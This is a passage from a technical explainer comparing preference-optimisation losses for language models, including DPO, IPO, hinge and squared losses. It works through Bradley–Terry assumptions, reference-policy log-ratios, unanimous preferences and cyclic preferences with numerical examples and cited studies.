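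All six curves have the required downward slope at zero, f′(0) < 0. For a convex loss, this is enough for training to favour the text that most judges prefer. Suppose a fraction η of judges prefer text A to text B, and z is the scaled gap in A's favour. The average loss on the pair is η f(z) + (1 − η) f(−z), and its slope at z = 0 is (2η − 1) f′(0). If A has a majority, this slope is negative, so a small gap in A's favour lowers the average loss and no gap in B's favour can do so. This holds even if the judges' verdicts don't follow Bradley–Terry or any other formula, but it assumes that the pair's gap can move freely. For example, if most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can match all three majorities.

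Theorem 1 also applies only to global minimisers, which training a neural network may not find. Tang and colleagues warn that the equivalence arguments behind DPO and similar methods depend heavily on reaching a global minimiser, and that reducing the loss step by step doesn't necessarily control KL divergence. For some data, no minimiser exists. If every judge prefers the same text, the logistic loss keeps falling as ρ grows, so no finite gap minimises it.

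Even a global minimum leaves much of the policy undetermined. A dataset with two texts for a prompt determines only how the ratio of their probabilities should change. A policy could fit that pair perfectly while giving 99 per cent of its probability to a third text that is not in the data. That policy would still be optimal for some reward function that fits the pairs, namely one that gives the third text an enormous reward. The theorem guarantees that such a reward function exists, but not that it is sensible.

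### What Bradley–Terry adds if it is true

If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and there is enough data on enough pairs, the reward function that minimises the logistic loss equals the true reward plus a constant for each prompt, as Rafailov et al. and Tang et al. both note. The constant does not change which policy is best, so DPO's ideal solution is the policy that RLHF would reach with the true reward.

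For instance, suppose that 80 per cent of judges prefer text A to text B. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward difference is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The average logistic loss on the pair is lowest when βρ equals this difference, while the average exponential loss is lowest when βρ is half of it, about 0.69. The same halving occurs for every pair, so under Bradley–Terry the exponential loss has the same ideal policy as the logistic loss with β doubled.

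The Savage loss recovers the full 1.39. It equals (1 − σ(βρ))², the squared error of the predicted probability when the winner's target is 1, and its average is lowest when the predicted probability of a response winning matches the true share of judges who prefer that response. So even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, it does not by itself determine the choice of the logistic loss. That choice comes from maximum likelihood, which is usually justified by its efficient use of limited data.

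These results assume unlimited data and an unrestricted policy. Under those assumptions, some changes to the loss curve are equivalent to changing β, and others don't affect the ideal solution. The curves may still behave differently in a real training run.

### What the reference policy changes

Switching from plain log-probabilities to log-ratios can change the training target much more than switching between these loss curves. Suppose the reference policy gives the winner a log-probability of −60 and the loser −50. The winner starts 10 behind, perhaps only because it is longer. A hinge on the plain gap, with a margin of 1, reaches zero when the winner is 1 ahead, so the gap has to shift by 11. With the same hinge on ρ, which starts at 0, the gap has to shift by only 1. The winner is then still 9 behind, so the loser is about 8,100 times as probable.

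If the winner starts 10 ahead instead, the plain hinge is already zero and the pair doesn't affect training. The hinge on ρ still requires a shift of 1.

| | Winner starts 10 behind | Winner starts 10 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Shift needed, hinge on plain gap | 11 | 0 |
| Final gap, hinge on plain gap | 1 | 10 |
| Shift needed, hinge on ρ | 1 | 1 |
| Final gap, hinge on ρ | −9 | 11 |

In general, a hinge on ρ with margin δ is a hinge on the plain gap with a different margin for each pair:

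max(0, δ − ρ) = max(0, (δ + reference gap) − plain gap)

BRIO varied its margin with the distance between two texts in a ranking. Here the margin varies with the reference policy's own preference, regardless of the texts' quality. The advantage is that training doesn't treat a pair's difference in length or common wording as an error to correct. The drawback is that it doesn't treat a real error in the reference policy's ranking as one either. With the commonly used β = 0.1, the margin on ρ is 10, which in this example would bring the two texts exactly level.

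*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* tested this change while keeping the hinge. On one of its two tasks, with the original human preference pairs, the win rates in an automatic side-by-side comparison were 15.69 per cent for the hinge on plain log-probabilities, 22.89 per cent for the hinge on log-ratios, and 24.01 per cent for DPO. The reference policy therefore accounted for most of the difference between the plain hinge and DPO.

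The other task gave weaker support. With pairs selected by the RSO method, the log-ratios raised the win rate only from 69.26 to 70.84 per cent. A separate reward model, used as a second judge, scored the plain hinge slightly higher, at 84.40 per cent against 83.45 with log-ratios. Log-ratios can help a good deal without any change of curve, but how much they help depends on the task and how quality is measured.

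### Choice models and proper losses

*Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general theory that divides DPO into three links: from policy to reward, from reward to choice probability, and from choice probability to loss. The middle link comes from a theory of human choice, and the other two come from the theory of proper losses, which the statistician Leonard Savage developed in 1971. A loss is proper if a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. For example, if it rains on 80 per cent of days like today, forecasting 70 or 90 per cent gives no advantage over forecasting 80 per cent.

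Zhou and colleagues replace Bradley–Terry with a much wider class of choice models. The probability of choosing one text over another can be any strictly increasing function F of the difference in their values, as long as F(z) + F(−z) is at most 1. Under Bradley–Terry the sum is always 1, because a judge has to pick one of the two texts. A sum below 1 allows for judges who decline to choose, for instance because the texts are too different to compare.

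Their main theorem states that for any strictly monotonic loss curve and any choice model in this class, there is a proper loss that links the two. The revised version of the work, *DPO Unchained* (2025), concludes in a section titled "The human choice model vanishes" that a researcher can choose the loss curve without committing to a theory of how people choose. The curve needn't be convex either. In a small test with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, two of three non-convex curves beat the exponential loss, with win rates of 54.5 and 53 per cent, and the third lost with 44.6 per cent. These are averages of only two runs, so they show little more than that such curves can be used to train a model.

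The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proper loss exists. That loss may use different formulas to penalise the verdicts "A beats B" and "B beats A", whereas ordinary preference training applies the same curve to both. For example, the theorem allows the exponential loss to be paired with Bradley–Terry, but standard training with that loss doesn't recover Bradley–Terry's probabilities. For the pair on which 80 per cent of judges agree, the loss settles at a scaled gap of 0.69, which the Bradley–Terry sigmoid σ(z) converts to a probability of 67 per cent. The steeper σ(2z) gives the correct 80 per cent. The choice model therefore still matters for interpreting the trained gaps as probabilities, though not for finding a curve that trains.

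The squared loss falls outside the theory because it rises again once the gap passes its target. The ordinary hinge is also excluded because it is flat beyond its margin, so it is not strictly monotonic. Neither exclusion is evidence that the loss trains badly. Zhou and colleagues observe that IPO may stay within the range their theory covers, depending on the size of the gaps during training.

Under this theory, DPO's log-ratio, which comes from the KL penalty, is much harder to replace than its logistic curve. In DPO, a text's reward depends only on that text's own probability relative to the reference policy, apart from a constant that cancels when two texts are compared. Zhou and colleagues prove that with more than two possible texts, KL divergence is the only penalty in their framework with this property. Other penalties can require the probabilities of texts outside the pair, which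 would take much more computation, although the paper describes a class of penalties that largely avoids this. The uniqueness result assumes that the penalty comes from a proper loss, which they justify by requiring that the trained policy be the best starting point for another round of training.

### Do DPO and RLHF have the same solution?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation relies on a hidden assumption, namely that the best RLHF policy gives the winner a higher probability than the loser. This isn't always so. Under the best policy, the plain gap is

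reference gap + [r(winner) − r(loser)] / β

If the reference policy strongly favours the loser, the reward difference may be too small to reverse the order. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the sum is positive for every pair in the data.

Their condition correctly identifies when the RLHF solution ranks the winner first, but not when the two methods agree. For example, if the true reward difference is 0.5 for the pair that starts with a gap of −10, 62 per cent of judges prefer the winner. With β = 0.1, the best RLHF policy raises the gap by 5, to −5. If the data reflect the judges' disagreement, the logistic loss is lowest at βρ = 0.5, which also gives a gap of −5. The two solutions are identical even though the condition fails. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra of the derivation holds whichever text is ahead.

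DPO and RLHF disagree when the data contain a single verdict for each pair. The logistic loss then has no minimum at any finite ρ, so minimising it keeps pushing ρ upwards, whereas the RLHF solution for a fixed reward has a finite gap. This can happen whether the reference policy favours the winner or the loser.

The practical concern is still reasonable, because DPO can make progress on a pair without ranking the winner above the loser. Yang and colleagues report that their condition fails for 45.5 per cent of preference pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The average contribution of the reward was 0.20, compared with a standard deviation of about 47 for the reference gaps, so the percentage is close to the share of pairs for which the reference policy gives the loser a higher probability. The percentage also depends on the scale of the rewards. At β = 0.1, a contribution of 0.20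 means an average reward difference of 0.02, which implies an almost even split among judges under Bradley–Terry. If the true differences are larger, fewer pairs violate the condition.

They also show that as β grows, the logistic loss divided by β approaches max(0, reference gap − plain gap). This is a hinge whose margin is the reference gap. Because that margin can be negative, a pair can have a low loss while the loser is still more probable. The limit describes ordinary DPO poorly, however. At β = 0.1, the slope of the loss at ρ = 10 is still more than half its slope at ρ = 0, so training continues to widen the plain gap well beyond the reference gap.

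As a remedy, Yang and colleagues add a positive margin inside the logistic loss, in a method called Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO). To test it with poor reference policies, they trained Llama on rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the dataset and used the resulting models as references. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of conversational answers, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 15 to 17 per cent, compared with 24 to 28 per cent for CPO.

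Another of their tests suggests that negative margins are not the whole explanation. They ran DPO with the normal reference policy but replaced every negative reference gap with zero. This variant reached 23.86 per cent, compared with 33.97 per cent for CPO. Most of CPO's advantage there must come from something else, such as the size of its extra margin or how the margin varies between pairs.

### Did the derivation do more than choose a curve?

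The reference policy is the best argument that DPO's derivation shaped its loss. SLiC used a frozen model only in an optional regularization term, while DPO put one in the score itself. The KL objective explains why that score should be a log-ratio of the policy's and reference model's probabilities rather than some other comparison. The RSO results suggest that including the reference model in the score can matter more than the choice between hinge and logistic losses.

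The derivation also gave β a meaning as the weight on the KL divergence penalty, which converts rewards into changes of probability. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1, which corresponds to 73 per cent agreement among judges, gives a target ρ of 10. A difference of 2, or 88 per cent agreement, gives 20. SLiC, by contrast, uses the same margin whether judges are almost evenly split or nearly unanimous. This interpretation of β depends partly on Bradley–Terry, because the model defines the scale of the rewards. With the exponential loss, the same agreement would give half the target ρ.

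DPO's lack of a separate anchor is harder to attribute to the derivation. In theory, DPO needs no second term to keep the model close to its starting point, because the log-ratio already includes the KL penalty. But DPO's loss, like BRIO's ranking loss, depends only on differences between scores, so both texts can become less probable without changing the loss. The theoretical protection applies to the optimal policy for a sensible reward, not to every policy with a low loss. DPO also relied on ordinary training beforehand. For the dialogue task, which had no suitable reference policy, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers.

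The log-ratio and the role of β as the weight on the KL penalty, however, come from the KL objective, and GPO keeps both with any loss in its family. On this view, Bradley–Terry and maximum likelihood were only used to choose the loss function f. This is correct, but it doesn't make the whole derivation unnecessary. GPO appeared after DPO and starts from the same KL objective, so a researcher who adopts its hinge on ρ still uses most of Rafailov and colleagues' argument.

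The DPO experiments can't separate the effect of the curve from that of the log-ratio, because none of the baselines applied a different curve to ρ. DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time according to GPT-4, compared with 57 per cent for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. The other baselines included fine-tuning on preferred texts, lowering the probability of rejected ones, and choosing the best of many samples.

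## Why did IPO use a squared loss?

When every recorded verdict on a pair favours the same text, DPO's logistic loss has no minimum at any finite gap. Azar and colleagues traced this problem to the objective behind DPO. They wrote a more general objective and replaced the part that can become infinite. To optimise the new objective directly from recorded verdicts, they found a squared loss whose minimum is at a finite gap.

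### One objective for DPO and IPO

The general objective, called ΨPO, judges a text by how often people prefer it to other texts:

maximise E[Ψ(η)] − τ · KL(P ‖ P_ref)

Here η is the probability that a judge prefers a text from the trained model P to a rival text drawn from μ, the distribution that supplied the texts in the dataset. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function of η, and τ is the weight on the KL penalty, like β in DPO.

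Suppose first that Ψ is the log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, η is σ(r(text) − r(rival)), and the log-odds undo the sigmoid, leaving r(text) − r(rival). Averaged over rivals, this is the text's reward minus a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. The objective is therefore equivalent to RLHF's, and it has the same ideal policy as DPO.

| Preference probability η | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
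|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 | infinite |

Log-odds stretch the probability scale near 0 and 100 per cent. Raising η from 50 to 73 per cent adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99 to 99.6 per cent. Azar and colleagues doubt that the two improvements should count equally. IPO instead uses the identity function, Ψ(η) = η, which gives it the "I" in its name, so the first improvement counts for 0.23 and the second for 0.006. Its objective is the average probability that the model's text is preferred to text drawn from μ, minus the KL penalty.

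### Certain preferences defeat the KL penalty

For any Ψ, the best policy has the same form as in DPO's derivation, except that the average of Ψ(η) over rival texts replaces the reward. The log-ratio gap between two texts is therefore the difference between their averages, divided by τ.

If every judge prefers text A to text B, the log-odds are infinite and stay infinite when divided by τ. The best policy therefore gives B zero probability, however large τ is. With the identity function, each text's average lies between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1/τ, and a larger τ always keeps the policy closer to the reference.

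Preferences are unanimous more often in datasets than among people. If 80 per cent of judges prefer text A to text B, three judges picked at random will all choose A about 51 per cent of the time, and the preference will then look certain in the data. If only one judge compares the texts, the preference will always look certain.

RLHF should have the same problem, since its reward model also learns from a logistic loss. Azar and colleagues argue that, in practice, regularisation keeps the reward model from fitting the verdicts fully. Its reward differences stay finite, so the KL penalty can still limit the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) note in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that a reward model's loss on new data can start to rise after one pass through the training set, which is also a practical reason to stop reward training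 early.

### From the objective to the loss

Let w be a text's average chance of beating a rival from μ. IPO's best policy satisfies this equation for any two texts, with ρ measured as the first text's log-ratio minus the second's:

ρ = [w(first) − w(second)] / τ

One could estimate w with a model and use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. To avoid both steps, Azar and colleagues turn the equation into a regression:

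1. **Square the error.** Average (ρ − [w(first) − w(second)]/τ)² over pairs of texts from μ. The best policy makes this zero.
2. **Replace w with verdicts.** The dataset doesn't contain w, only a verdict I, which is 1 if the first text won and 0 if it lost. The new loss is (ρ − I/τ)².
3. **Use each verdict in both orders.** With the winner first, the gap is ρ and the target is 1/τ. With the loser first, the gap is −ρ and the target is 0. The average of the two errors is ½[(ρ − 1/τ)² + ρ²].
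4. **Complete the square.** This equals (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²). The last term is a constant, which leaves the IPO loss, (ρ − 1/(2τ))².

The target is therefore midway between 1/τ and 0. At τ = 0.1, those values are 10 and 0, and the target is 5.

The second step needs a proof because the average verdict on a given pair is η, not w(first) − w(second). The proof relies on ρ being a difference between two separate scores, s(first) − s(second), and on both texts coming from μ. Once expanded, the two squares differ only in constants and in the product of ρ and the target. The average of that product over all pairs equals the average of (2w − 1)s/τ in both cases, so the two losses have the same minimum.

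This step also explains why IPO uses a squared error. The average of the targets minimizes a squared error, so noisy verdicts of 0 and 1 can replace the unknown probabilities. The median would minimize an absolute error instead, and for a single pair judged many times, the median is the majority verdict.

Tang and colleagues derive the same loss differently. For a reward model trained with the squared loss, the best reward is w plus a constant (or 2w plus a constant when the target is 1), whatever the judges' preferences are. Replacing the reward difference with βρ then gives IPO.

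Azar and colleagues prove that the regression in step 1 has only one solution if μ covers the same texts as the policy. Language-model datasets often contain only two texts per prompt, which is far from full coverage. IPO therefore leaves the probabilities of texts outside the data undetermined, as DPO does. Limiting the gap within each pair isn't enough to limit the KL divergence of the whole policy.

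### What happened in the small examples

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few fixed actions without a prompt. The reference policy gave all actions the same probability.

When there are two actions and the first is always preferred, IPO's best policy chooses the first with probability σ(1/(2τ)). This is 99 per cent at τ = 0.1, 62 per cent at τ = 1 and 51 per cent at τ = 10. DPO's best policy always chooses the first action, whatever the value of τ.

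The next example has three actions and one verdict per pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. Azar and colleagues trained a policy for 18,000 steps at several values of τ, with ten random seeds for each setting. DPO always moved towards choosing A every time, while IPO stayed close to the reference when τ was large. The exact minima of the two losses agree with this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
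| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 44.8% | 32.1% | 23.0% |
| IPO, τ = 10 | 34.5% | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| DPO, any τ | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Tang and colleagues repeated this example with their six losses at β = 1. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses led to a policy that always chose A. The hinge, truncated quadratic and squared losses kept the policy closer to the reference. The two groups differ in slope at large gaps, where only the losses in the first group keep falling.

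A hinge on ρ therefore also prevents an infinite gap, though less tightly than a squared loss. At β = 1, the squared loss is lowest when A has a probability of 56 per cent, while the hinge first reaches zero at about 67 per cent if training spreads the three scores evenly. The logistic loss can also have a minimum at a finite gap with an added penalty. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) penalises lowering the probabilities of the training texts, and shows that for a single pair, a suitable penalty puts the minimum at the same gap as IPO's.

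Azar and colleagues' other two examples are less convincing. One is meant to show that DPO gives zero probability to an action, C, that never wins, while IPO lowers C's probability only to a limit set by τ. This matters because many texts in real data appear only once, as losers. But the published dataset contains just two comparisons, A over B and B over A, so neither loss depends on C's score and neither can produce the reported result. The dataset is probably misprinted. If C had also lost once to A, the logistic loss would push C's probability to zero, while the squared loss would stop lowering it once the gap between A's and C's scores reached 1/(2τ).

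The last example has four actions, and the first three form a cycle. Each entry is the probability that the action in the row beats the one in the column:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Action 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Action 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Action 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

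At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured action 4, which beats each of the others, and DPO favoured action 1. Azar and colleagues say DPO favoured action 1 because log-odds magnify its 99 per cent chance of beating action 2.

The probabilities in the table don't support this explanation if all pairs are equally common in the data. At the minimum of the logistic loss, each action's predicted average chance of winning equals its actual average. An action with a higher average therefore gets a higher score, so action 4 comes first under DPO as well. Averaging the log-odds also puts action 4 ahead, by 0.82 to 0.60. DPO's reported choice may reflect the particular verdicts the experiment sampled. With enough data, the two methods should rank these actions in the same order and differ only in the gaps between their scores.

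### Are preferences ever certain in real data?

Tang and colleagues reply that real preferences are "almost never deterministic", so losses that keep falling as the margin grows also behave reasonably in practice. Judges certainly disagree, and *ROPO* (2024) cites many studies in which 20 to 40 per cent of preference labels, whether from people or language models, were wrong or ambiguous. If a dataset recorded that disagreement for each pair, the logistic loss would reach its minimum at a finite margin.

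Most datasets don't record how far judges agree on a pair, because they hold one verdict per pair, or at most a few. A pair that splits judges 60 to 40 then looks as certain as one on which they all agree, and a mistaken label pushes the gap towards infinity in the wrong direction. Fisch and colleagues prove that minimising the logistic loss drives ρ to infinity for every pair, whatever the value of β, in a simple case where no text appears in two pairs and the model has a separate parameter for each text.

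Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true. Three options have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the dataset compares the first option with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. Minimising the logistic loss gives a good estimate of the first reward gap but an infinite estimate of the other. The single comparison also has a 27 per cent chance of favouring the third option, which would then appear infinitely better than the first. The infinite estimates come from having too few comparisons, since the model itself is correct.

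The problem is less severe in real models because they share information between pairs, for instance when a text appears in several comparisons. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the logistic loss is lowest at the reference policy, because each text wins once and loses once. In general, the loss is lowest at finite scores unless the texts can be split into two groups where one group won every comparison with the other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) finds that connections between comparisons are one of the main influences on how quickly a model can learn scores from limited data. But when each prompt has only two texts, there are no such connections.

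The other way is through the network's weights. Suppose a dataset has 100 similar pairs, each judged once, and the shorter text won in 80. A model that could not tell these pairs apart would give them all the same gap, as if 100 judges had compared a single pair, and a finite gap would minimise the logistic loss. But if the model can tell them apart, it can memorise all 100 verdicts and keep widening every gap. Fisch and colleagues expect that large models can do this, because such models have billions of parameters and far fewer training pairs.

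Sharing weights therefore protects a model mainly while it is still learning what the pairs have in common. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can limit overfitting. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study DPO, IPO and SLiC after a finite number of steps instead of at convergence, because this is closer to how people train language models. A model trained to convergence on single verdicts does risk infinite gaps, but the argument doesn't show that a short DPO run comes close to them. Long training runs of DPO and IPO are a better test of that risk.

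IPO avoids infinite gaps by giving every recorded verdict the same finite target, although repeated verdicts that disagree pull the gap below it. *Margin Adaptive DPO* points out that a uniform target is too high for pairs whose texts are nearly equal in quality and too low for pairs whose texts differ greatly. Fisch and colleagues instead give each pair its own finite target. They train a separate reward model, which DPO had removed, and use a squared loss to match βρ to the difference between the two texts' rewards. IPO is the special case in which the winner always has a reward of 1 and the loser 0.

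### IPO still gives each text a single score

IPO drops the Bradley–Terry link between reward differences and choice probabilities, but it still assumes that one score per text is enough, because its derivation depends on ρ being a difference between two scores. Wills and colleagues point out that for any three texts A, B and C, the score differences A − B, B − C and C − A must add up to zero. Using a larger model doesn't remove this constraint, which applies to any method that uses score differences.

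The constraint affects IPO even when the verdicts are consistent. In the three-action example, the target gap for each pair is 1/(2τ). But if A leads B by that much and B leads C by the same amount, A must lead C by twice the target. The gaps that minimise the total squared loss are 1/(3τ) for A over B, 1/(3τ) for B over C and 2/(3τ) for A over C, so no gap equals the target. A hinge loss avoids this conflict because it doesn't penalise a gap for being too wide.

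IPO's score also depends on which rivals the data contain. In the four-action example, action 4 has the highest average when all rivals are equally common. If 70 per cent of the rivals were action 2 and 10 per cent were each of the others, action 1 would have the highest average, at 0.79 compared with 0.73 for action 4. DPO's ideal scores don't depend on the mix of rivals if the Bradley–Terry model is true. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the model is false, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often, so the scores then depend on the mix.

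Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, remove the dependence on a fixed set of competing texts. Their online version of IPO draws both texts from the current model, so the competing texts change as the model does, and a separate preference model judges which is better. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the minimiser of this loss is a Nash equilibrium, where neither of two policies can do better by changing alone. Each policy is scored on how often its text is preferred to the other's, minus a KL penalty for departing from the reference.

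## What does each loss learn about how strong a preference is?

A single verdict records which text won, but not how strong the preference is. One measure of strength is the share of judges who agree. A model can learn this share when many judges compare the same pair, or when it treats many similar pairs alike. Each of the three losses converts the share into a different gap between the two texts' scores.

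### One pair with many judges

With unlimited data, the best scaled gap z between texts A and B minimises the average loss, η f(z) + (1 − η) f(−z), where η is the share of judges who prefer A. For the logistic loss, the slope of this average is σ(z) − η, so the minimum is at z = log(η/(1 − η)), where the predicted probability σ(z) equals η. For the squared loss, the minimum is at z = 2η − 1. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) gives both formulas.

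Between z = −1 and z = 1, the average hinge loss is a straight line, 1 − (2η − 1)z. If A has a majority, the line slopes downwards until z = 1. Past that point, the majority's verdicts add nothing to the loss and the minority's make it rise. The best gap is therefore 1, whatever the size of the majority.

| Judges who prefer A | 50% | 60% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 0 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.94 | 4.60 |
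| Squared loss | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Hinge loss | −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When most judges prefer sequence A to sequence B, minimising any of the three losses gives A the higher score, but only the logistic and squared losses let us recover the share of judges who prefer A. If z is A's score minus B's, that share is σ(z) for the logistic loss and (1 + z)/2 for the squared loss. With the hinge loss, the gap is 1 whether 51 or 99 per cent of judges prefer A.

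The logistic and squared losses give nearly the same result for weak preferences. Tang and colleagues show that, close to a gap of zero, the logistic loss is approximately a squared loss with half the β. At 60 per cent agreement, DPO with β = 0.1 has its minimum at ρ = 4.05, and IPO with β = 0.05 has its minimum at ρ = 4. The losses differ on strong preferences, where going from 95 to 99 per cent agreement raises the value of βρ at the minimum by 1.65 for the logistic loss but only 0.08 for the squared loss.

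### Three texts that follow Bradley–Terry

With more than two texts, the gaps have to fit together, because each one is a difference between two scores. Suppose that 80 per cent of judges prefer A to B and 80 per cent prefer B to C. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds multiply. They are 4 to 1 for each of these pairs, so they are 16 to 1 for A over C, which means that 16 judges in 17 prefer A. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best gaps are:

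| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who prefer the first text | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Logistic loss, each pair on its own | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Logistic loss, all pairs together | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Squared loss, each pair on its own | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Squared loss, all pairs together | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Hinge loss, each pair on its own | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge loss, all pairs together | 1 | 1 | 2 |

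The logistic gaps fit exactly, since log-odds add when odds multiply. The squared-loss gaps can't fit exactly because 0.6 + 0.6 does not equal 0.88, so minimizing the loss gives a compromise. Converted back to probabilities, these gaps predict that 75 per cent of judges prefer A to B and 99 per cent prefer A to C, which underestimates agreement on the close pairs and overestimates it on the distant one.

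Choosing the logistic loss therefore matters when Bradley–Terry is true. The squared loss would recover the rewards exactly under a different model, in which a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.5 plus half the difference between the rewards of A and B. Agarwal and colleagues call this linear model less realistic than Bradley–Terry. In the example, it would imply that 110 per cent of judges prefer A to C.

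The squared loss's error is small when preferences are weak. If 60 per cent of judges preferred A to B and 60 per cent preferred B to C, Bradley–Terry would give 69.2 per cent for A over C. The squared loss would predict 59.7 per cent for each of the two close pairs and 69.5 per cent for A over C. With many near-even pairs, it would be hard to tell from the trained gaps which model of judges was right.

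### The hinge loss can create a tie

The hinge loss gives equal spacing in the example, but not for all preferences. If 60 per cent prefer A to B and 60 per cent prefer B to C, the loss is lowest when the gap between A and C is 1, and it stays the same however that gap is divided between the two smaller ones, even if A and B are tied. When the two shares are equal, as here, a gap of 1 between A and B and another of 1 between B and C is the unique minimum only if each share is above about 63 per cent.

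With unequal steps, the hinge loss can have its only minimum at a tie. Suppose that 55 per cent of judges prefer A to B and 80 per cent prefer B to C, so Bradley–Terry gives 83 per cent for A over C. The hinge loss is lowest when A and B have the same score and C is 1 below them. Moving A up by 0.1 would lower the loss on A and B by 0.01. But it would push the gap between A and C past 1, which would raise the loss on that pair by 0.017 because 17 per cent of judges prefer C.

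Gao and Zhou prove in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (2012) that the hinge loss has this weakness in a closely related problem. Their task is to score positive items above negative ones when each item's label is partly random. If exactly one of two items is positive, the chance that the first is the positive one follows the Bradley–Terry model, with each item's log-odds of being positive as its reward. Even with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, minimising the hinge loss does not guarantee the best possible order.

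They also prove that a convex loss does guarantee it if the curve is differentiable everywhere, never rises and slopes downwards at zero. The logistic loss meets these conditions, as does the truncated quadratic loss, which is the square of the hinge. In the example with 55 per cent, the truncated quadratic loss puts A ahead of B by 0.09.

The tie depends on disagreement between judges. If everyone prefers A to C, a gap above 1 adds no loss, so A can also move ahead of B. The problem does not arise in BRIO, because ROUGE gives its candidates a fixed order. It is more relevant to *SLiC-HF*, which used human judgments.

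### Preferences that no single score can represent

People's preferences may not fit Bradley–Terry. Wills and colleagues measure the misfit with triangle-curl. For any three texts A, B and C, they find the best gap for each pair separately, then add the gaps for A over B, B over C and C over A. Gaps between scores must add up to zero, so any remainder is an inconsistency that scores can't reproduce. Triangle-curl is the average of the squared remainder over randomly drawn sets of three texts.

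For the logistic loss, the separate gaps are log-odds, and triangle-curl is zero exactly when the preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Wills and colleagues point out that the same test works for other losses that use score differences, if it uses each loss's own ideal gaps. The table applies the test to four sets of preferences. The three percentages in each set are the shares who prefer A to B, B to C and A to C.

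| Preferences | Remainder, logistic | Remainder, squared | Remainder, hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry: 80, 80, 94 | 0 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Linear: 60, 60, 70 | −0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal majorities: 80, 80, 80 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Cycle: 80, 80, 20 | 4.16 | 1.80 | 3 |

Whether one score per text is enough therefore depends partly on the loss. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, one score per text can give every pair its ideal gap under the logistic loss but not under the squared loss. For linear preferences, the reverse is true. The hinge loss fits neither kind of preference because its ideal gap is 1 for every pair. If text A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, then A must score 2 above C.

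None of the losses, including IPO's, can fit the cycle, because all three gaps around the triangle would have to be positive. Fitting it would require a model that scores pairs of texts directly instead of giving each text its own score.

Preferences can have curl even when their order is consistent. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer A to B, 80 per cent prefer B to C, and 80 per cent prefer A to C. The best logistic scores rank A first and C last, as they should, but they predict shares of 73, 73 and 87 per cent for those three pairs. These shares are the closest Bradley–Terry approximation in KL divergence, the kind that Pukdee and colleagues describe.

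For the logistic loss, Wills and colleagues also bound how much curl raises the lowest possible loss. If a network can represent any scores, its lowest possible loss exceeds the minimum for unrestricted gaps by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. In the cycle, the best scores are all equal. If the texts are drawn independently, so that the same text can come up twice, the triangle-curl is 3.84. The bound is then 0.16, and the actual excess is 0.13. Their lower bound, which needs extra assumptions, is about 0.026 for this example, so it shows that curl raises the loss but greatly underestimates by how much.

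These results don't show how much curl real preferences have. Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl to future work, and a dataset with one verdict per pair contains no direct measurement of the log-odds. Their theory also excludes unanimous preferences, for which the log-odds are infinite.

### Does a margin guarantee the right order?

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, consider a different limit that comes from the network instead of the preferences. Some pairs of texts are so similar that a network can barely give them different scores. Suppose the scaled gap between the scores of two near-synonyms can never exceed 0.001. The logistic loss is then 0.6931 for a tie and 0.6926 for the largest gap in the right direction. A network could be within 0.0005 of its best possible loss and still not have learned which text is better. Mohri and Zhong conclude that, without a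 margin, a loss close to the network's minimum guarantees nothing about the order.

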